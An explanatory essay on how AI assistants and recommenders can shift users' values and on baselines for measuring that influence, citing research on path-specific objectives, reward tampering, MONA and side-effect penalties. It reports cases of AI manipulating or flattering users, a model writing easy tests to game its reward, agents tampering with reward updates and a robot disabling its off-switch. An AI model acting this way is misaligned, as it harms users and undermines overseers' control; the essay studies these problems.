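The same thing can happen in the worked example with Ruth. Suppose she enjoys hearing about her ambitions and rates that approach 0.32 at the time instead of 0.30. The approach's total under the path-specific objective rises to 0.84, which beats 0.83. The assistant now plays up her ambitions only because she likes it. She still ends the month at 0.56, so the divergence is the same as when the assistant had an incentive to change her values.

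The method therefore protects people only if their values are "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be like this, because most people can think critically while others push them in many directions.

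A person's values may plausibly remain stable under the influence of one voice among many, but this is less plausible with an assistant they consult every day, in private and on almost everything. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given their present world-view, is also the content that might radicalise them. They add that an example can prove a system is unstable, but stability is hard to prove and is a matter of degree.

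In a sharper example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Bob returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his values, and its objective scores everything by those initial values, the system will show him the theories at every step and he will never recover. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The system prevents his recovery even though it has no incentive to control his beliefs by the definition in *Agent Incentives*, since its reward would be the same whatever he came to believe. By the broader definition in the 2024 paper, it does have an incentive for influence, because every optimal policy changes his trajectory.

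Choosing inaction as the default avoids the problem in Bob's case but creates another. The path-specific objective then closely resembles the natural-shifts reward and would push Derek into becoming a poet for the same reason.

The approach can also remove too much. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tests path-specific objectives in two simple games, cutting the path by which one agent influences another's decision. In one game, an agent can earn reward only by influencing a second agent that has to bet on a hidden value. With the path cut, the first agent learns nothing and the second has no information to guide its bet. The objective blocks honest help along with deception, because both work by changing what the other agent does. A tutor trained this way could still teach well if its reward also covered something other than the delicate state (here, the pupil's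 fondness for algebra), such as exam results. Its teaching could make the pupil fonder of algebra as a side effect, but training would not reward it for that.

### What an experiment cannot identify

The objective is hard to estimate when the same event changes both a person's needs and her values. Suppose the assistant advises Ruth to apply for a promotion and she gets it. Her new job changes the help she needs, which the reward should take into account, and what she later cares about, which the reward should ignore. To score the advice, the designer has to know what would happen if the promotion changed Ruth's needs but her values developed as they would have without it.

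An experiment can give some people the advice and others the default, but nobody receives both at once, so the group averages don't show how the same person would have fared under each. Over a single time step, researchers can avoid this problem because the action affects Ruth's circumstances and her values separately. They can measure each effect and combine them.

Farquhar and colleagues rely on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. It shows that experiments cannot identify the effect along the paths the designer wants to count whenever some variable affected by the action lies on both one of those paths and a path the designer wants to leave out. Ruth's job is such a variable, and so is the robust state at the next step in their general diagram. The problem therefore arises in almost any realistic case that lasts longer than one step.

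They reply that a simulation can supply what an experiment can't, because its designer wrote the rules and can run the same simulated person through both histories with the same chance events. Outside a simulation, further assumptions about how a person's responses under different conditions relate to one another can make the effect identifiable, and milder ones may at least bound it. They also point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as the action can't affect the estimated values.

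This last reply is the strongest, and it describes the main advantage over a penalty. The reply about simulation depends on how well anyone can simulate a person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured shifts in people's beliefs over 1,035 conversations with language models and asked leading models to predict them. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted for about 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. Some models regularly predicted too much change and others too little. Beliefs are not values, and a model built for the purpose might do better. But a designer who used one of today's models to simulate Ruth would be training the assistant to serve values she might never have held.

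### Earlier proposals with the same structure

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older proposals work in much the same way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents whose users update the reward function over time, which gives an agent an incentive to tamper with the updates. Its "counterfactual reward function" is the one the users would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This amounts to a policy baseline with the reward function as the delicate state. A drawback is that the agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. If Ruth changed her mind because of something she learned through the assistant, it could keep acting on what she wanted before.

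*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function it arrives at depends only on facts about the environment, not on the agent's actions. In the paper's example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximise what that person would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

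In experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, a simulated robot learns from its parents whether it should become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary robot avoids asking. Without an answer, it counts half the banker's reward, so it pursues banking and expects to score 4.9, but its true score is −0.1. A robot that uses the answer its mother would have given pursues medicine and scores 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues warn that an agent will almost certainly be able to steer any learning process that people can modify while it runs. This is a problem for an assistant that its user should be able to correct at any time.

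Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which doesn't require estimating how anyone's values would otherwise have changed. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the learner isn't there to benefit from the changes it made. This worked in two small test problems but not in their recommender simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues ran it in the same simulation, it slowed drift at first but later produced more, because the constant moves eventually made the networks more accurate. They attributed the failure to the copies diverging over time and the learners returning to them.

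### Language models

Recent work has applied related ideas to language models, though mostly to protect the model's answers from the user's influence. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, keep a model's answer the same as the one it would give if the user were not pressing it to agree. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes training methods that stop irrelevant details about a user from changing the model's replies.

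A test in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of changing values. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be, which the overseer makes without seeing where the action leads. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It would gain nothing by changing Ruth this month so that she rates it more highly next month.

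Researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. A model that writes its own tests is much like an assistant that can shape the preferences by which its user will rate it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code passed them but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With the new method, which removed the incentive to write easy tests, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the unseen ones. Both kinds of training used the same rewards, so the difference came from removing the incentive and not from better supervision.

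The method prevents an agent from learning good long-term strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good, and the paper advises against using it on current systems. It also leaves the agent with an incentive to win the overseer's approval by manipulation, and it does nothing about flattery that is rewarded within a single reply. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central part in training assistants and can encourage flattery. An assistant could therefore get a good rating each day by telling Ruth how admirable her ambitions are, and months of such replies could change her values even though training never rewarded the change.

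## The case for judging the process of change instead of its distance

Some researchers judge a change in values mainly by how it came about. If months of flattery made Ruth care more about her work, people would object to the flattery rather than to the size of the change. A training course might change her values more, but few people would mind if she had chosen it and could drop it whenever she liked.

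The size of a change in values can mislead in both directions about how bad the change is. Suppose a year of evening classes raises the weight Ruth gives to work from 0.50 to 0.80, because she discovers a trade she is good at. Suppose instead that her assistant has learned that she is most suggestible late at night, brings up a rival's promotion then, and moves that weight by 0.02. A measure based only on distance would rate the classes fifteen times worse than the manipulation.

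The baseline is also open to question. Ruth's natural drift towards work, 0.02 a month, has causes. Perhaps her employer tells staff that leaving on time lets the team down. Without an assistant, she would reach 0.56 in three months. An assistant that helped her work out whether she agreed with her employer might leave her at 0.50, and a penalty on divergence would penalise it for the gap of 0.06. It is also hard to see why an AI system should protect the natural course of someone who grew up with propaganda or an abusive parent. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and how readily they obey or speak up for themselves.

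Defenders of the penalty can call it a reasonable hedge without claiming that natural change is good, but it guards only against harm done by the AI system. It does nothing about harm other people have already done, and it can discourage the system from helping to undo that harm.

### Being able to steer

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to say what makes a process of change bad. She starts from the claim that human values are malleable (Ammann, 2023, *1. Premise one*). In a later essay from the same series, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate when people can't direct the process and correct its course, or when something significantly impedes their ability to do so. By this standard, Ruth's evening classes are clearly legitimate, because she picked them and can argue with the teacher, skip a week or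 leave. The late-night remarks are not, because she didn't know that anything was happening and so couldn't correct it.

Ammann argues that recommender systems already cause illegitimate change, because their users play no meaningful part in the shift and the order of recommendations makes it harder for them to change course. Assistants could do the same more thoroughly. An assistant has to guess what its user wants, and its guesses improve if the user comes to want fewer things. Her example is an assistant that narrows someone's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. Nobody has to intend this narrowing. Her definition doesn't mention incentives, so it also covers the accidental drift that a path-specific objective doesn't address.

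In a comment on the essay, one of the researchers behind the 2022 penalty disagrees about the mechanism, arguing that most recommenders choose whatever is most likely to get a click now, and that clickbait can make people harder to predict later. The commenter's more serious objection is that even a wholly benevolent company would have a problem, because nobody knows how to specify exactly which changes are legitimate. Counterfactual preferences are an imperfect substitute for that specification. They may block some good changes, but the commenter argues that they at least guarantee that the system's effect isn't arbitrarily bad.

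This is a good argument for keeping a crude rule until someone can write a better one, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The natural-shifts reward pushes Derek into a poet's life that he hates, and he is doing well only by the values he would otherwise have had.

Ammann's criterion is also incomplete, because self-direction can't be the only test of legitimacy for people who are not yet able to exercise it. A six-year-old does not direct her own schooling and cannot leave it, yet learning to read will change what she cares about for the rest of her life, and hardly anyone thinks that change is illegitimate. The criterion fits an adult using an assistant much better.

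### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin would let each person decide which changes to their own preferences are acceptable. Building on work by Franklin and colleagues, they propose that systems learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about other preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish he didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about himself.

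People also have preferences about what they will want in future, which Ashton and Franklin call conative preferences. These can differ from how people feel about their present preferences. A man may feel sheepish about his taste in films, for example, but have no wish to lose it. People care, too, about what changes their preferences. Ruth might be happy to become more ambitious through a course or a good argument, but object to the same change if flattery produced it. Ashton and Franklin call this a preference-change preference, and it is the closest of these ideas to a judgement about process.

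On this account, a recommender can wrong people by moving them against their wishes, or by trapping them in preferences they would like to leave. The proposed safeguard is consent. Before showing users something that would change their preferences, the system would tell them so and ask whether they minded. Film classification already does a little of this by warning viewers what a film contains. A system could also show people what it has inferred from their viewing, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that describes them.

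The proposal can account for the man who wants to like mushrooms, which no measure of distance can do. It also relies on wishes that are fairly stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change even that. But the system can ask Ruth only about changes it can foresee. The language models that Shen and colleagues tested predicted shifts in people's beliefs only loosely, so a consent screen built on such predictions would often warn her about the wrong change.

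### Bob and Diana

The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows why a designer needs this kind of information. In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, the original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. After he comes to believe them, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Each version of Bob applies his ratings to every situation, including those in which he would have become the other version, so the original Bob doesn't want to be shown the theories even if he comes to believe them.

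Over three steps, the two selves would rate the whole history as follows. The last row gives them equal weight.

| Who is judging | Never shown | Shown once, then left alone | Shown every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 30 | −80 | −300 |
| Converted Bob | −300 | −100 | 300 |
| Average of the two | −135 | −90 | 0 |

The same numbers could describe Diana, tired and on the couch, and the trainer's nudge, instead of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Many people then reverse their judgement, perhaps because they think the energised Diana is closer to her better self. Others would call a nudge paternalistic, since she may have good reasons to rest. For anyone whose judgement does reverse, a rule that uses only these numbers must get at least one of the two cases wrong.

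We surely judge these changes partly by their outcomes, because conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. But we also judge how the changes come about. If the trainer got Diana off the couch by inventing a frightening test result, she would end up just as energised, but far fewer people would approve.

The model's reward functions can rate situations and actions, but they can't directly rate the change from one self to another, which is what a meta-preference is about. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the model. If Bob could rate becoming a believer at −1,000, and Diana could rate being coaxed into exercise at 50, their cases would no longer be mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues doubt, probably rightly, that designers could ever get all the relevant information from people in practice, but that is a reason to collect more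 of it.

### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing between selves. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total rating that a person in state θ would give the whole history, and a state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the rule then discards any that could be improved on for one self without making things worse for another. Economists call the remaining policies Pareto efficient, and the full rule is called Pareto unambiguous desirability. The rule doesn't require comparing one self's ratings with another's, and no self ends up worse off, by its own ratings, than under inaction.

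For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Each showing replaces a 10 with a −100 in the original Bob's ratings, so he rejects every policy that includes one. Tired Diana rejects every nudge for the same reason. The rule selects the default action in four of the five toy cases that Carroll and colleagues work through. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction passes the rule by definition, so the rule tends to be trivial without further assumptions.

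A more persuasive system makes the problem worse because it can turn Bob into more kinds of person, any of whom can veto an action. If it could make him believe conspiracy theories, the ratings he would give as a believer would also count against showing him an ordinary newspaper, even if the system never showed him a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues respond that if no useful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

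The rule does permit action when the selves agree on enough. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but all the selves, including the Taylor who is stuck, think staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore persuade Taylor into either career. The rule doesn't specify which career to choose or how the assistant may persuade Taylor.

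The fifth toy case shows why that omission matters. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This policy passes because every version of Charlie rates it at least as highly as inaction. Yet the frightened Charlie rates his situation at −5, while the calm Charlie rated his at −1. Carroll and colleagues describe the case as implausible and mark the policy as hard to assess, but it still shows that unanimous approval of an outcome is different from approval of the means.

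### Weighing the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would give each self a weight instead of a veto. He arrived at the idea after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. His present self might prefer to remain child-free, while the self he would become as a parent might prefer parenthood. He proposes treating a person in this position as a collective of selves with different values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes the result, which Pettigrew calls the Aggregate Utility Solution: the values of past, present and anticipated future selves all count, each with its own weight. In symbols, the value of an option is

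V(option) = Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(option)

where Uᵢ is how highly self i values the option and wᵢ is the weight that self receives.

This allows changes that a single dissenting self would block, but it is riskier when an AI system can choose which selves will exist. With equal weights, the best policy under the table above is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time. Each showing lowers the original Bob's total by 110 and raises the converted Bob's by 200, so the policy would avoid showing them only if the original Bob had more than about 65 per cent of the weight (200 divided by 310).

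Even that threshold depends on the two Bobs using the same scale. If the converted Bob is simply more excitable and all his ratings are ten times as large, the original Bob needs about 95 per cent. Carroll and colleagues raise a related worry that each self could keep exaggerating its ratings more than the other to get its way. They also note that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

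The weights could reflect how each self came about. If a self produced by deception gets no weight, the system leaves Bob alone. If the energised Diana gets more than about 35 per cent of the weight, the system nudges her. These are the answers many people want, but they depend on somebody having already decided which processes are acceptable.

### Looking back

Kanwal and Tran place the judgement at the end. Their reflective-endorsement constraint admits a policy only if

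D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end of the period, and D measures how strongly she would then prefer some readily available alternative. The tolerance ε sets how much regret is acceptable. The rule suits a woman who hated her piano lessons at ten and is grateful for them at thirty. It also catches the opposite pattern, in which a system pleases someone every day and leaves her wishing she had spent the year differently.

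They leave open how to measure D. A simple choice is how much worse the actual history is than the best available one, with both scored by the person's final self. If the system never shows Bob the theories, he ends up in his original state and has no regrets. If it shows them every time, he ends up converted and has no regrets either. But if it shows them once and then stops, he returns to his original state and regrets having seen them by 110. The constraint therefore permits the system to convert Bob as long as it never lets him recover.

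Besides limiting total influence, Kanwal and Tran require that a system should not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This "epistemic integrity" condition would rule out feeding Bob falsehoods but allow an honest nudge to Diana. It distinguishes the two cases by the means used, which none of the calculations above could do. However, it applies only to factual error, so an assistant could satisfy it and still wear Ruth down with true compliments.

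### When approval is part of the effect

Any test that relies on later approval faces the problem that the influence may have produced the approval. Carroll and colleagues describe a debate about this problem in the case of nudges, small changes that institutions use to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that the nudge might have manipulated the preferences they use to make that judgment, and he suggests that people should approve both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends that idea to whole policies.

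Requiring approval beforehand protects Bob, but it also rules out changes whose value people can't appreciate until they have made them. Before adopting, Pettigrew's earlier self might see little appeal in parenthood. Paul's work is about experiences that transform people in this way, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on it to argue that anchoring people to their current values may prevent such experiences. Advance approval is therefore too strict a test for these cases, but relying on approval afterwards would make the test too easy for a manipulator to pass.

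Meta-preferences help because they are harder to change, but Ashton and Franklin concede that they can be changed. A recommender could change what people want to want, and then change their preferences with their full permission. Nobody knows how easy this would be, but an assistant that talks with Ruth every day about what kind of person she hopes to be surely has a better chance of doing it than a film recommender. Holding the assistant to the meta-preferences she had on the first day would bring back lock-in. Ashton and Franklin allow appeals to still higher preferences, but the system could change those too.

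Ammann's criterion works better here because it depends on what people can do, not on whether they are pleased. Someone who is happy with the change but couldn't have steered the process still counts as a victim. The criterion is harder to apply when an assistant lets people leave but removes their wish to. Ruth, for example, can delete the app at any time but never wants to. Someone applying the criterion to her case would also have to check whether she knows what the assistant is encouraging, whether she still hears from people who disagree with it, and whether it really drops a subject when she asks. These are all easier to check early, while she still has doubts.

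### Judging conduct without a baseline

Judging the process still requires knowing what caused the change. Suppose the assistant once lied to Ruth about a colleague's salary, and she has since become more ambitious. If a friend's example changed her, the lie was still wrong, but the change is her own. To call the change illegitimate, we have to know that the lie contributed to it, which means knowing how she would have developed if the assistant had told the truth.

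One reply is to judge how the AI behaves rather than how far the person's values move. Lying, exploiting exhaustion and ignoring a request to stop are wrong whether or not they work, and a reviewer can find them in conversation logs without estimating how the person's values would otherwise have developed. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and understand how it works, so openness is not always a defence. This reply seems right for flagrant misconduct, and it gives rules about process a practical advantage over any limit on distance.

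Where causes do matter, a rough answer may be enough. If late-night prompts about rivals reliably make people more anxious to get ahead, a designer can ban those prompts without knowing how far they moved Ruth.

The reply is much weaker when no single act is wrong. An assistant could answer every question truthfully, stop whenever Ruth asked, and still bring up work slightly more often than her friends or her health. Over a year, that habit might shape her more than any lie. Someone could use a log to count how often each subject came up, but to call the balance a distortion, they would have to say how often a fair assistant would have mentioned work.

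## Which alternative history should count as the baseline

Anyone who complains that an assistant brings up work too often is comparing it with some other assistant. The choice of that baseline can change the estimated influence from large to small, or reverse its direction.

Leo, a hypothetical fifteen-year-old, uses an AI tutor for a year. His value state is the weight, from 0 to 1, that he gives to mathematics when he decides how to spend his time. He starts the year at 0.40 and ends it at 0.70. The table compares that 0.70 with where he would have ended under six baselines. The numbers are illustrative, and each gap is the difference at the end of the year, not a sum over the twelve months.

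| Baseline | Leo at year's end | Gap | What it counts as divergence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values frozen at the start | 0.40 | +0.30 | All change, whatever caused it | A tutor that stops him changing |
| A silent system, which he opens but which never replies | 0.35 | +0.35 | Everything the tutor's replies do | The help he would have found elsewhere |
| Random content | 0.45 | +0.25 | The effect of choosing lessons for him | The effect of a year spent on lessons of any kind |
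| The previous version of the tutor | 0.66 | +0.04 | The effect of the latest update | Everything the two versions have in common |
| The product he would have used instead, a recorded video course | 0.58 | +0.12 | What the tutor adds to the likely alternative | Any influence both products share, and any effect on his friends and school |
| A society without AI tutors | 0.75 | −0.05 | Effects through friends, school and media as well | Which tutor, or which company, caused the change |

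From these figures, someone could truthfully report that the tutor greatly increased Leo's interest in mathematics, hardly affected it, or slightly reduced it.

Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content face the same choice. Carroll and colleagues list the baselines such studies have used: a feed in reverse chronological order, another recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. Chronological order is the most common, but a tutor has no equivalent, because its lessons don't exist until it writes them. A tutor could choose content at random, but this is a poor substitute for having no tutor, because it would still fill Leo's evenings with mathematics. Even random recommendations shifted users' interests in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues.

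Because the previous version and the video course already exist, a researcher can give them to real students. But they can share a fault with the tutor. If every product on the market teaches students to care more about speed than understanding, comparing any two of them will show no effect.

### Starting state, inaction and restarted inaction

Researchers working on side effects have studied baselines in more detail than anyone else in AI safety. A side effect is an unnecessary change that a system makes to its surroundings while doing its task, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the system's reward at every step:

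r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They test three choices of s′ in small grid worlds.

One possible baseline is the starting state. In a conveyor-belt restaurant, a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so a robot penalized for departures from the starting state has a reason to take it off the belt. In simulations by Krakovna and colleagues, the robot did so under two of the three distance measures they tried. A tutor with this baseline would likewise have a reason to stop a new friend from interesting Leo in music.

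Another choice is inaction from the start, the state the world would now be in if the system had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that history too, so the robot leaves the dish alone. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot is penalised at every later step for as long as the vase stays intact. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting". A tutor that earned its reward from Leo's exam results would have a similar reason to talk him out of mathematics once the exam was over.

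Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid both problems by restarting the comparison at every step. Their baseline is what would happen if the system did nothing now, given everything it has already done. The robot receives a penalty once for rescuing the vase and would receive another for putting it back. A variant of this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in the 2018 experiments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's penalty, which compares each action with a designated baseline action.

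Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about what has arranged the world well. The starting-state baseline assumes that the values Leo had in September were good, and inaction from the start assumes that the course he was then on was good. Restarted inaction assumes the same of whatever course he is on now, including the part the tutor is responsible for. That assumption is sensible for a factory robot, which should respect the changes people keep making to the factory, but much less sensible for a system that may have changed the people themselves.

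### Fifty small steps

Suppose a rule forbids the tutor from moving Leo's values more than 0.02 from where they would be if it stayed silent in that session. Each of fifty sessions moves them by 0.01. Assume for simplicity that his values wouldn't otherwise change and that none of these effects fades.

| Session | Gap from silence in this session only | Gap from silence since the start |
|---|---|---|
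| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Each session stays within the limit, but together they move Leo from 0.40 to 0.90. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the tutor would have exceeded the same limit in the third session.

The rule misses the accumulated shift only because it combines a restarted baseline with a limit on each step. The systems built by Krakovna's and Turner's groups are instead penalized at every step, so fifty shifts of 0.01 add up to a penalty of 0.50 before weighting. Measured from the start, the same shifts would add up to 12.75 (0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.50), because the tutor would be penalized for each shift again in every later session. When all the shifts go the same way, the total of the restarted penalties is therefore a fair measure of how far Leo has moved. It still may not stop the tutor, which will continue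 as long as the reward from each session exceeds the small penalty.

Companies can make the same mistake when they test each new version of a product only against the previous one. Ten updates that each add 0.04 would all pass a limit of 0.05, but together they would add 0.40. A company could catch this by comparing each new version with the same old one.

Restarting the comparison also tends to miss effects that take time. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one step gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing it with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for each later step, which is 250 at their experiments' default of γ = 0.996. They address this by simulating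 several further steps of inaction after each option and comparing the results.

Simulating further ahead does not solve every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. A tutor might likewise persuade Leo to give up the school play for a mathematics competition. Once he has left the cast, a penalty that restarts at every step gives the tutor no reason to mention that he could still rejoin.

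For this reason the 2020 paper recommends measuring from the start. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explains a drawback of this choice. A baseline that encourages a system to undo its unwanted delayed effects also encourages it to undo the wanted ones, as the robot did with the vase. One way around this is to reward a task only for as long as it stays done. Leo's tutor would then be rewarded for what he still understood months after the exam.

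That trade-off matters only when the baseline is part of a training objective. An auditor's measurement gives the tutor no incentive to offset anything, as long as nobody trains the tutor on the result. Auditors can therefore measure from the start without the drawback that led Turner and colleagues to restart the baseline.

### What "doing nothing" means for a tutor

Side-effect researchers can usually take the meaning of inaction for granted, because a grid world has an action that means "stay put". But Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that even in a grid world, inaction can mean either that the system takes no action or that nobody ever turned it on. The difference hardly matters for a robot standing in a corner, but it changes the baseline for Leo. With a tutor that never replies, he sits through his study sessions in front of an unresponsive screen and ends the year at 0.35, whereas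 if he had never had the tutor, he would have used the video course and ended at 0.58.

Inaction can also be drastic. The 2018 paper gives the example of a system driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no side effect. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task. Similarly, if an AI tutor is halfway through comforting a student who has failed an exam, almost anything it says next could look harmless compared with a baseline of silence.

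In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a less capable policy to stand in for inaction. For Leo, that could be a tutor that only marks his answers. This is more realistic than silence, but somebody has to decide what the simpler tutor does, and this one may teach Leo to care about marks.

Krakovna and her colleagues say that the baseline is what happens by default, not what ought to happen. It is used to exclude changes the system did not cause. If a bad teacher would have put Leo off mathematics anyway, the tutor did not cause that loss. This works well in simple worlds. In the 2020 experiments, an agent that earned extra reward for keeping future tasks possible took the sushi off the belt in every episode. When a baseline removed the reward for tasks that would have become impossible anyway, the agent stopped taking the sushi. Those experiments don't show which default to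 use for a person, and the 2020 paper leaves the choice of baseline policy to future work. Carroll and colleagues, who assume in their 2024 paper that a do-nothing policy exists, say that designers should be especially cautious about influence wherever such a policy is hard to define.

### One student leaves, or all of them

If Leo gives up the tutor for the video course, he ends the year at 0.58, which makes it look as if the tutor adds 0.12. But his classmates still have their tutors. Because they work alone with them in the evenings, nobody goes to the school's mathematics club any more, and the school has closed it. If no student had an AI tutor, the club would still be open and Leo would end the year at 0.75. The whole difference between the two societies has two parts:

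0.70 − 0.75 = (0.70 − 0.58) + (0.58 − 0.75) = 0.12 − 0.17 = −0.05

Leo's own tutor raises his interest in mathematics by 0.12 when everyone else has one too, but everyone else's tutors would lower it by 0.17 if he had none. Together these effects come to −0.05, so he ends up slightly less interested in mathematics than he would have been if no one had a tutor.

Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's outcome depends on which treatment other people receive. (In the work on side effects, the same word means a robot meddling with events, such as the customer's meal.) The notation vₜ(p) rules out interference because it makes Ruth's values depend only on her own assistant's policy. Allowing for interference means writing vₜ(p, q), where q stands for the systems everyone else uses.

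This limits what individual withdrawal can reveal. A researcher who takes the tutor away from a few hundred randomly chosen students and leaves it with everyone else will estimate the 0.12. Enrolling a few thousand would make that estimate more precise but no closer to −0.05. Studies in which some people leave a social media platform while their friends stay on it have the same limit. Students without the tutor may also pick up the enthusiasms it promotes from classmates who have it, which makes the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller.

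Assigning whole schools to have the tutor or not would capture its effects on the club and most of Leo's friends. It would miss effects on what newspapers print, exam boards test and universities expect, all of which might change if AI tutors disappeared everywhere.

The right figure depends on the decision being made. Leo's parents can decide only whether he has a tutor, so they need the 0.12. A government deciding whether to allow AI tutors in schools needs a figure closer to −0.05.

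### Many ways to have no AI

The figure of 0.75 assumes that the mathematics club would have stayed open, but the phrase "had there been no AI tutors" doesn't specify this. Perhaps schools would have spent the money on video courses for everyone, the club would have closed anyway, and Leo would have ended at 0.55. Compared with that history, AI tutors raised his interest by 0.15 instead of lowering it by 0.05.

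Philosophers have studied this problem in general terms. David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), holds that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some possible world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A but without C. Robert Stalnaker, in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), holds that it is true when C happens in the single world with A that is most like the actual world.

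The two accounts differ when several worlds are equally close. A standard example concerns what would have been true if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. They might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the actual world. On Lewis's account, it is false that they would have been French and false that they would have been Italian. On Stalnaker's account, as he later developed it, neither claim is definitely true or false, although it is true that they would have been one or the other.

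If the worlds where the club survives and where it closes are equally close to ours, neither philosopher's account makes it true that Leo would have cared more, or that he would have cared less, about mathematics without AI tutors. More data would not help, because even a researcher with a perfect model of Leo, his school and his country would still need someone to choose which world without AI to simulate.

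Lewis accepts that similarity between worlds is vague and that what matters to it varies with the context. He later argued that in ordinary cases we consider worlds that match ours until shortly before the event in question. For Leo, this suggests a world that matches ours until last September, when AI tutors stop working. That baseline is fairly definite, but it keeps everything AI had already done to Leo, his friends and his school, so it hides accumulated influence, just as restarting does. A world in which nobody ever developed AI tutors would remove those earlier effects, but it would have departed from ours many years ago and could by now differ in almost any way, which makes the comparison less definite.

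### Chance

Even a precise baseline allows more than one trajectory. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and Leo's year also depends on which teacher he gets and whether he falls ill. Suppose the tutor would leave him at either 0.60 or 0.80 with equal chance. Two independent runs would then differ by 0.20 half the time, so the average gap would be 0.10 even though the policy is the same in both.

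Measured influence should be zero when a policy is compared with itself. Comparing the two distributions of trajectories, as Carroll and colleagues do in the 2024 paper, correctly gives no difference in this case. With this method, we also only need to estimate how likely the possibilities were, not which teacher Leo would have had or how each random choice would have turned out.

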